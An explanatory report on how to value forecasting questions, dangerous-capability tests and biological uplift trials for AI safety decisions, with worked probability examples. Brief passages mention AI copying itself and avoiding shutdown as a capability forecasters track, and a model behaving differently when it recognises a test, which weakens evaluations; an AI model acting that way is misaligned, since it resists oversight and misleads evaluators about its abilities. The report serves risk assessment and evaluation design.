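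The ratings may be unreliable. Forecasters' first answers often broke the rules of probability, such as by implying that extinction and another event were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. Between July 2023 and the first half of 2024, two of the superforecasters raised their probability of extinction about fourfold, years before any shortlisted question was due to resolve.

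Interviews are also slow and expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of the work. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model proposed a related one that should resolve within a given 30-day period. *CruxBench* measured information gain by how far the original question's market price moved around the time the related question was answered. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. More capable models generally did better, so newer ones may well have improved on this.

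Small differences in wording sometimes changed a question's score a lot. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The price moved when police arrested two men, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and the second question scored 0.002 bits.

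### Questions that might settle an argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven "concerned" experts and eleven "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

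One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who trusted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while a no would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without these capabilities appearing. Yet the institute estimated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

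The institute thinks people who disagree this much are unlikely to find any single question that would bring them much closer, because if one existed, they would probably disagree less already. Much of the disagreement was also about the distant future. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

A decision-maker may not need to settle the groups' disagreement. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, both groups' medians are already high enough to justify it. If the threshold is 5%, the groups disagree about what to do, and they would still disagree if the gap between their medians narrowed by 1.2 points.

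### An informative answer that changes nothing

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if the model is dangerous, so the action threshold is 5%. Before release, the company can answer one of two questions. It could give the model a written test to see whether it outscores expert virologists, or pay for an uplift trial to see whether the trial finds that the model gives novices no help.

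| | Does it outscore the virologists? | Does the trial find no help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 30% | 10% |
| Probability of danger after a yes | 34% | 4% |
| Probability of danger after a no | 14% | 21.8% |
| Information gain | 0.036 bits | 0.017 bits |
| Share of maximum gain | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Value to the company | 0 | 0.02 |

The written test gives twice as much information, but the company should add safeguards at either 34% or 14%, as it would have without the test. The trial has a one-in-ten chance of showing that the company can do without the safeguards.

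Without the trial, the company would pay 1 for safeguards. If the trial finds no help, which happens 10% of the time, the company skips them and faces an average loss of 4% × 20, or 0.8, which saves 0.2. The average saving is therefore 10% × 0.2, or 0.02. If the safeguards cost $250 million, an answer from the trial is worth $5 million before subtracting the trial's cost.

### Work back from the threshold

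The company could have ruled out the written test from the start by calculating how strong the evidence had to be. Its 20% estimate is odds of 1 to 4, and its 5% threshold is odds of 1 to 19. To lower the estimate to the threshold, an answer must divide the odds by at least 4.75, which means it must be at least 4.75 times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous.

The figures in the table imply that the trial would find no help for 12% of harmless models and 2% of dangerous ones, a ratio of six. On the written test, about 75% of harmless models and 49% of dangerous ones would fail to outscore the virologists, a ratio of only 1.5, which is well short of 4.75.

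For people already above the threshold, experts need to suggest events that would be reassuring, because more alarming news can't change what those people do. The institute's interviewers usually asked for alarming events, and sometimes switched to reassuring ones when an interviewee's estimate was very high. The experts who later rated the questions put the chance of extinction at about 17% on average. For a precaution with a threshold of 5%, the most useful question for them would be one whose answer might bring their estimate below 5%.

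The superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25%, so alarming news would have to raise it twentyfold to change the decision. Only one question had a possible answer that would raise it that much on average. It asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and whether experts would then judge the world's response ineffective. Anyone who waited for a yes to that question would be acting only after those deaths.

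### When later decisions are unknown

The written test has no value to this company because it faces only one decision and knows the threshold for that decision. With a different threshold, the test might be the better choice. In the next table, the probability of danger stays at 20%, the preventable loss is $5 billion, and the cost of the safeguards varies.

| Cost of safeguards | Threshold | Value of written test | Value of uplift trial |
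|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| $250 million | 5% | 0 | $5 million |
| $500 million | 10% | 0 | $30 million |
| $750 million | 15% | $35 million | $55 million |
| $1 billion | 20% | $210 million | $80 million |
| $1.5 billion | 30% | $60 million | 0 |

Suppose the company must decide now about the $250 million safeguards and may later have to decide about a $1 billion package that would prevent a separate $5 billion loss. If the chance of facing that later decision is more than about 4%, the written test is worth more than the trial.

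The main argument for using information gain is that it suits someone who has little idea which decisions will come up, because it adds up an answer's value at every threshold, with the same weights as the log score. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that one decision-maker values every piece of information at least as much as another does when the first in effect faces the second's decision plus an additional one.

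Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, worked out which measures of information match the value of news in some decision. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains their result, a measure of uncertainty qualifies if it is zero for someone who is certain and is concave, which means that learning something can't increase it on average. Entropy meets both conditions, so information gain is always the value of an answer to someone, but that person's decisions may be very different from the company's.

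A question can also have information gain when its answer matters only in combination with others. Suppose the company could run four different written tests, each as informative as the first, with results that are independent once we know whether the model is dangerous. No single test would change the company's decision, so if it valued each one separately, it would reject them all. But there is a 27% chance that the model would fail to outscore the virologists on any of the four, which would lower the probability of danger to 4.3%. Together the tests are worth 0.037, nearly twice as much as the trial.

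Dai and colleagues found some evidence that information gain is useful in practice. They gave three other AI forecasters the answers to the questions each model proposed. Answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions improved the forecasters' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, and answers to questions from models with higher information gain generally helped more. However, GPT-5.4 came third on information gain and its questions helped only a little, apparently because many were about announcements rather than concrete actions.

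Information gain, like a broad score, suits an institute that publishes for everyone. A company can instead make a table like the one above for the decisions it expects to face over the next year or two, and weight each row by how likely that decision is to come up.

### Do people update as they said they would?

All these calculations rely on people predicting how an answer would change their minds. Two surveys about biological risk give a rough check.

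Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030, but the researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

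If experts had updated as they predicted, their estimates should have risen about fivefold. But Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts later that year or afterwards, and the median was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The comparison is loose because the participants were different and the definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some participants may also not have known about o3's result. Even so, the survey suggests that people may react less to an answer than they expect to.

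Parry and colleagues also asked participants to predict the results of the 153-novice laboratory trial described earlier, in which AI models made no significant difference. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

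Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a precaution would halve its probability. The precaution is worth up to $1.5 billion a year if the annual risk is 0.3%, and up to $1 billion if it is 0.2%. The trial should therefore change a government's decision only if the precaution costs between $1 billion and $1.5 billion a year. Participants said that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, they would put the risk at 0.7%. The same precaution would then be worth up to $3.5 billion a year, so that result could affect many more decisions.

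### Ask for the risk with and without the action

Williams and colleagues also asked the experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts' median estimate of the risk of an epidemic was then 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, when they also assumed that AI companies had made their models harder to trick into giving dangerous help and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

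Someone deciding whether to adopt these measures needs both numbers. Suppose a forecaster agrees with both and thinks there is a 60% chance that the measures will be adopted, but gives only one overall forecast, which would be 0.74%. An official might decide that this risk is low enough to do without the measures, but the risk would then be 1.25%.

The two separate forecasts also give an estimate of what the measures are worth. At $8.75 million per life, 100,000 deaths represent a loss of $875 billion, so lowering the probability by 0.85 percentage points is worth about $7.4 billion a year if AI has the capability. This estimate is rough because the difference between two medians may not match the effect that a typical expert expects.

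The forecasts being compared should also differ only in what the decision-maker controls. An AI company can make its own models harder to trick, but it can't pass a screening law. It needs one forecast with its safeguards and one without them, both under the same assumption about the law.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Asking for the risk "if the law passes" and "if it doesn't" can still give a misleading answer, because whether the law passes is also evidence about the world. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will attempt a biological attack next year. Governments would pass a screening law with 90% probability after an attempt and 10% otherwise. The later risk of an epidemic is as follows:

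| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| After an attempted attack | 1% | 3% |
| No attempted attack | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The law cuts the risk by two-thirds whether or not there has been an attempt. But a careful forecaster should put the risk at 0.75% if the law passes and 0.66% if it doesn't. The risk looks higher with the law because governments mostly pass it when the danger is high. These are conditional forecasts. The official needs causal forecasts, which give the risk if governments adopt the law whether or not there has been an attempt (0.36%) and the risk if they don't adopt it in either case (1.08%).

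Conditional forecasts are right for warning signs. A high score on a virology test is evidence that a model could help someone start an epidemic, even though the score wouldn't cause one. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in their trees to cause or prevent extinction.

Using a conditional forecast to choose an action can be a serious mistake. McCaslin and colleagues asked whether there would still be no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, meaning an AI with broad abilities that also passes tests of whether it is safe and does what people intend. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were about a fifth lower on average if the answer was yes. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes as a sign that nobody would have built AGI at all. The lower estimates don't imply that governments could reduce the risk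 by obstructing research on making AI safe.

Williams and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having experts assume the same AI capability with and without the safeguards. But an expert could still lower the estimate by reasoning that governments with screening laws are probably more careful in other ways too.

One way to get a causal forecast is to suppose that the action depends on something that reveals nothing about the danger. For example, the official could ask forecasters to imagine that a court will decide on 1 March, on a procedural point, whether a screening law takes effect. They would estimate the risk under each ruling, assuming that everything before that date is the same in both cases. They should still allow for the ruling's consequences, such as attackers turning to suppliers in countries without a screening law.

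## Work out what a dangerous-capability test is worth before running it

A company can estimate what a capability test is worth before paying for it, using the same arithmetic as for a forecasting question. The estimate requires a probability that the model is dangerous and a rough error rate for the test.

### The calculation

1. Write down the probability of danger before the test.
2. List the results the test could give.
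3. Work out how likely each result is, and what the probability of danger would be after it.
4. Note the cheapest action after each result.
5. Compare the average expense with the test and without it.

Suppose the company puts the probability of danger at 30%. Safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20, so the action threshold is 5%. Without a test, the company should add the safeguards, because its average loss without them would be 30% × 20, or 6.

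The test has a sensitivity (hit rate) of 80% and a specificity of 70%, so its false alarm rate is 30%. The result is either a warning or a pass (the evaluators found no danger). For 1,000 models like this one, the results would be as follows.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 240 | 210 | 450 | 53% |
| Pass | 60 | 490 | 550 | 11% |

Both probabilities are above 5%, so the company should add safeguards after either result, and the test is worth nothing to it. If the company skipped the safeguards after a pass, its average expense would rise from 1 to 1.65, made up of 0.45 for safeguards and 1.2 for missed dangers.

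With a sensitivity of 95%, only 15 dangerous models would pass, along with the same 490 harmless ones. A model that passed would have a 3% chance of being dangerous, so the company could skip the safeguards for it. Measured in multiples of the safeguards' cost, the company would pay an average of 0.495 for safeguards and 0.3 for missed dangers, a saving of 0.205. A perfect test would save 0.7, so this one has 29% of the value of perfect information. If the safeguards cost $250 million, the test is worth about $51 million before subtracting its price.

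| Sensitivity | Chance of danger after a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.9% | 0 |
| 90% | 5.8% | 0 |
| 91.4% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 95% | 3.0% | $51 million |
| 99% | 0.6% | $108 million |

The test's value stays at zero until its sensitivity reaches about 91%, then rises steeply. Each harmless model that passes saves the company 1 unit, but each dangerous model that passes loses it 19.

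Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes a similar check for businesses deciding whether to fund trials of AI products. The value of perfect information is the most that any test could be worth. In this example it is $175 million, so the company can turn down any test that costs more without estimating how accurate the test is. For a cheaper test, the company estimates the value of what it could learn from that test. If that value is less than the test's cost, Srivastava recommends against funding the test unless there is some other reason to.

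### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A rule-out result brings the probability of danger below the action threshold. The company starts with odds of danger of 3 to 7 and needs odds of 1 to 19, so a harmless model has to be at least 8.1 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. With the 80% test, it is only 3.5 times as likely (70% against 20%). Eliminating every false alarm would only raise the ratio to 5. The company should therefore pay for higher sensitivity, and it needs at least 88% even with no false alarms.

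Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (its report on how it tested the model) describes two kinds of tests. Rule-out tests establish that a model is below a capability threshold, and rule-in tests establish that it has crossed one. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually involve human uplift trials and are much harder to run.

A rule-in test would be useless to the company in the example, which already plans to add safeguards. It would be useful to a company that put the probability of danger at 2% and planned to release the model without them, since only a warning could change that plan. The 80% test can affect the decision only if the prior is between about 2% and 16%, and the 95% test only if it is between about 2% and 42%.

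### Why a pass is weak evidence

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* treats testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model may fail a task only for lack of the right prompt or tools. This limits the value of testing for a company that already plans to add safeguards, since only a model's failures could change that plan, and failing a test doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability.

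Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, can greatly affect a test's result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from hacking. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. If the danger threshold had been 50%, the model would have passed the first test and failed the second.

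Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. That seems right, but the company in the example only needs dangerous models to pass rarely enough, and weak elicitation can easily let too many through. Suppose the test catches 95% of dangerous models when the evaluators elicit well, but only 50% when they elicit badly. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, an 8% chance of bad elicitation would be enough to eliminate the test's value.

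For misuse, evaluators only have to draw out as much as an attacker could. Unlike most attackers, they can use versions of the model without safety training and train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages over an attacker who steals the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very probably miss some abilities even with these advantages. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which lowers the test's sensitivity by an amount that is hard to measure.

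An evaluator can roughly estimate how sensitive past tests were by retesting older models with newer tools and counting how many of those that passed now trigger warnings. If one in five does, a company should be reluctant to skip safeguards because a model passed.

### When every new model scores above the line

If every new model scores above a benchmark's danger line, harmless and dangerous models trigger the same warning. The warning then doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous, so the benchmark has no value for any decision.

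Anthropic reached this point with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Its threshold was 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already scored above it, so Anthropic called the test saturated. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8% (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, 2025).

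The disagreement comes from two meanings of "saturated". With a threshold of 22.1%, the test could no longer rule out danger, but it could still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Scores have continued to rise, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview at 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic could set a higher threshold, but it would need evidence of how much more dangerous a model scoring 50% is than one scoring 30%. Ho and Berg consider a poor score on such benchmarks reassuring but a good score highly ambiguous.

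All the models tested can also score below the danger threshold. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, although two earlier Claude models had beaten them on 18. Anthropic's threshold was 27. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because they depended on human graders, so a score below the threshold should lower the probability of danger only slightly.

When benchmarks can't rule out danger, companies depend more on human testers. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same judgment for Mythos 5.1 in September, found that it relied mostly on human-run tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. If three experts worked independently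 and each had an even chance of finding a danger, they would all miss it one time in eight. The test's sensitivity would be 87.5%, slightly too low for the company in the example even with no false alarms.

Anthropic held its September judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version of the model. The tests could still have been valuable, because a worse result might have led to stricter safeguards. To judge the tests' value, we would need to know what Anthropic had planned to do after each possible result.

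### Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
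| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

All participants made critical errors. Anthropic's analysis found that uplift of 2.8 times or less would be acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards.

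The small groups justify that caution. Anthropic doesn't explain what its ± figures mean. The most favourable reading is that they show the spread among individual participants. If that's right and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, so the trial couldn't show whether the uplift was above or below 2.8.

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores can't go above 100%, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so the line may have been reachable. It also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but didn't define the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it could mean the gain divided by the assisted group's score, which would make the two lines equivalent.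 If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the assisted group would have needed to score 105%.

Scores can't exceed 100%, so the trial could never have ruled danger in. It could still have ruled danger out, because that depends only on the lower line, which corresponds to a score of 70% that participants could have reached. The larger problem is the use of a ratio, because the highest possible ratio depends on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 40%, no model could have exceeded a ratio of 2.5, and every model would have been below the lower line however dangerous it was.

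Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the objection. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the trial again but does not mention the thresholds. It calls such trials imperfect proxies, since a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and hands-on skill. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards, because its tests had left the danger plausible.

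### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on skill directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

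Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. There were some signs that AI helped: 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

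How much uplift this result rules out depends on how danger is defined. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had proposed counting AI as a dangerous "lab coach" if it raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. The middle column of the table below shows, for each definition, how many times more likely the trial's counts are if AI has no effect than if it is dangerous, using the completion rates that best fit each case. The last column applies that factor to a prior of 30%.

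| "Dangerous" means that AI… | Evidence for no effect | Chance of danger after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| adds 10 percentage points to the completion rate | 38 times | 1% |
| triples the odds of completion | 6 times | 7% |
| doubles the odds of completion | 2.4 times | 15% |

For participants like these and the models of mid-2025, the trial rules out a 10-point rise at a 5% threshold. It can't rule out a tripling of the odds, because so few people finished in either group. If the true completion rate without AI were 3%, tripling the odds would add fewer than six points.

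A result that isn't statistically significant can still justify a precaution. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised completion of the core tasks by about a third (1.32 times, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35). If AI raised the success rate of the science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.32%, his central values would imply about 250 extra expected deaths a year, a loss of $2.2 billion. If one company's model accounts for a tenth of that loss and its safeguards would prevent half of the company's share, as in the earlier example, the safeguards are worth about $110 million a year. That narrowly justifies paying $100 million for them, but not $250 million.

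The trial also provides little evidence about other attackers or later models. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. One of the researchers, in a post for METR (2026), called the results a snapshot of mid-2025.

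That snapshot is probably already out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a major reason for the null result, a repeat with current models could easily turn out differently.

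Computer-based tests have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on biology problems, and those with AI did substantially better than those with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter article critical of the study, gives their accuracy as about 17% with AI and 5% without it. A company that relied only on such tests might therefore get warnings about models that would be of little help in a laboratory.

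Laboratory trials can also be too easy. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some of them with Claude. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for Claude to help. A trial is most sensitive when a fair number of the control group succeed and a fair number fail.

### Which models to send to a costly trial

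Some of Anthropic's tests have an inconclusive middle range. On its long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules danger out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between calls for more testing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 64% on the other, both in that range. A company can apply the same idea across tests by using a cheap benchmark to decide which models need an uplift trial.

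Suppose the company with a 30% prior uses the 80% benchmark described above, and the trial has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The company should run the trial only on models that pass the benchmark. After a benchmark warning, the probability of danger is 53%, and a trial that found no uplift would only lower it to 11%. The company would still add safeguards at 11%, so the trial would waste money. After a benchmark pass, the probability is 11%, and a trial that found no uplift would lower it to 1.3%, which is low enough to skip the safeguards.

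With a prior of 2%, most of the value comes from following up warnings. The table shows each plan's value per model, before subtracting the cost of testing, assuming safeguards cost $250 million.

| | Prior of 30% | Prior of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Trial only, for every model | $24 million | $73 million |
| Benchmark, then a trial after a warning | 0 | $65 million |
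| Benchmark, then a trial after a pass | $88 million | $11 million |

With the 2% prior, running the trial only after a warning gives up $8.5 million of value per model but avoids 69% of the trials. It is the better plan if a trial costs more than about $12 million.

These figures assume that the benchmark and the trial make independent errors, which might not be true if, for example, poor elicitation affects both. If the trial caught only 60% of the dangerous models that had passed the benchmark, the $88 million would shrink to about $2 million. A second test is worth much more if it could catch what the first one missed, so a company that has already used a written benchmark should generally prefer a laboratory trial to another written test.

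*Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, a commentary on an Anthropic document, describes a related policy in which Anthropic gives its stronger safeguards to every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. Anthropic runs automated tests on all frontier models and reserves uplift trials for less capable models near the boundary. This is sensible because the more capable models will get the safeguards whatever the trial results.

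### Weighing the cost of testing

Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial. Laboratory trials take a lot of labour. Participants in the 153-person trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours altogether. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would come to about $570,000, before any spending on staff, equipment and materials. If a trial holds up a release, the delay adds to the cost.

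Saving money on a trial can make it worthless if it leaves the trial with too little statistical power. Power is the trial's sensitivity, or its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and they calculated afterwards that this left the trial with only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completion and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

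Suppose a company starts with a 30% probability of danger, counts a tripling of the odds as dangerous, and assumes a false alarm rate of 5%. If a trial with 90% power finds no significant effect, the probability of danger falls to 4%, and the company can skip the safeguards. With 73% power, it falls only to 11%. The company would then keep the safeguards whatever the result, so the trial is worth nothing to it in advance. By a standard approximation, restoring 90% power at the observed completion rates would take about 260 people. If a trial with 153 people costs $5 million, one with 260 would cost about $8.5 million and be worth $24 million. Detecting a doubling of the odds with the same power would take about 800 people.

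The required trial size depends heavily on the share of people who succeed without AI, which the researchers had badly overestimated. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to measure this rate in advance. A pilot could justify its cost just by showing that the planned trial is too small to affect the decision.

Automated tests are cheaper, but their cost also rises with difficulty. Bova found that when a task takes a person twice as long, testing an AI on it costs roughly twice as much. If the tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels, the hardest level takes up about half the budget. In his simulations, evaluators short of money drop the hardest tasks first, although these are often the ones needed to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

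Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, rather than for every release. One trial would then have to inform decisions about several models, including some released after it ended. Between trials, evaluators could check the accuracy of each new model's laboratory advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. If a new model gives much better advice than the models in the last trial, the company should stop relying on that trial to rule out danger.

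## Allow for lead time, levels of response and the option to wait

The calculations so far don't account for the months it can take to build safeguards, the choice between weaker and stronger ones, or the option to wait for a better test, which sometimes makes more sense than deciding now.

### Set the trigger below the danger level

If an ability doubles every d months and a company needs T months to build safeguards, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) while the company builds them. To finish in time, the company has to start before the ability passes 1/2^(T/d) of the dangerous level.

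*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If safeguards take six months to build, time horizons would grow in that time by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, at that rate. A company that thinks a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours should therefore start building safeguards when the time horizon reaches about 31 hours.

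T has to include every delay between crossing the trigger and having working safeguards. If the company tests once a quarter, a model could cross the trigger the day after a test, which would raise T from six months to nine.

| Total delay | Margin if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Margin if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
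| 9 months | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The last column roughly matches the trend from 2019 to 2025. A company that relied on that trend and needed six months to prepare safeguards would have set its trigger at the danger level divided by 1.8. If ability doubled every 3.6 months, models would go from the trigger to the danger level in about three months, and the safeguards would be about three months late.

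Experienced forecasters have made similar mistakes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The longest measured at the time was about five hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The 95% interval for the 12-hour measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. A company with a trigger at 31 hours couldn't have told from this result whether the model had crossed it.

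Errors in the time horizons themselves matter more here than errors in their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would keep the six-month margin between about 2.9 and 3.6. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress. If the company defined the danger level by the score of a model it had already studied, the same error would affect both numbers and mostly cancel out. If it defined the danger level as real projects that take a person 100 hours, it would need to multiply its margin by 2.3, to about 7.3.

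A constant margin also assumes that time horizons grow steadily. Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so a margin in that range would have disappeared unusually fast. Current time horizons are well above that range, but difficulty could also level off across some ranges of longer tasks. And if AI speeds up AI research until the doubling time halves, safeguards that take six months to put in place will need a tenfold margin.

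Lower triggers mean more false alarms, but the company can limit their cost by building safeguards at one trigger and switching them on at a higher one. Suppose the $100 million safeguards from the earlier example cost $20 million to build and $80 million a year to run, and would prevent a loss of $5 billion a year if the model is dangerous. Having them ready six months sooner would prevent $2.5 billion of that loss. The company should start building when the probability of danger reaches about 0.8%, and switch the safeguards on at 1.6%.

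By contrast, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, expect that in many situations a weather agency should require a higher probability for an early warning than for one at the usual time, so that it retracts fewer early warnings. The same reasoning applies to a company that publicly announces that a dangerous model is coming, because it may have to retract the announcement, but not to one that starts building safeguards without announcing it.

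### How late the tests will notice

These margins assume that the company notices when an AI model crosses the trigger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* gives a way to estimate how long that might take. Its mathematical model assumes that danger can be measured on a single scale, y, and that tests can be ordered by the level of danger they detect. The tests' sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which they detect abilities around level y. Evaluators report the highest level they detect. A test for a level above the AI's true ability never detects anything, so there are no false alarms.

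If the AI's true level is y_t, the probability that evaluators have noticed it crossing a threshold y* is

P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

With a constant sensitivity k, this becomes 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)). If k is 0.5 per unit and the AI is two units past the threshold, the probability is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, so evaluators would still miss more than a third of such models.

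The reported level is also too low on average, and the gap approaches 1/k as AI improves. When the sensitivity k is 0.5, that limit is two units. If each unit is one doubling of ability, a model would typically be about four times as capable as its results indicate.

The paper gives an example with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and AI that improves by one unit per period. With a sensitivity of 0.5, evaluators have an 8% chance of never noticing that the AI has crossed the threshold. When they do notice, they are 1.5 periods late on average. Quadrupling the sensitivity cuts this average lag to 0.5 periods.

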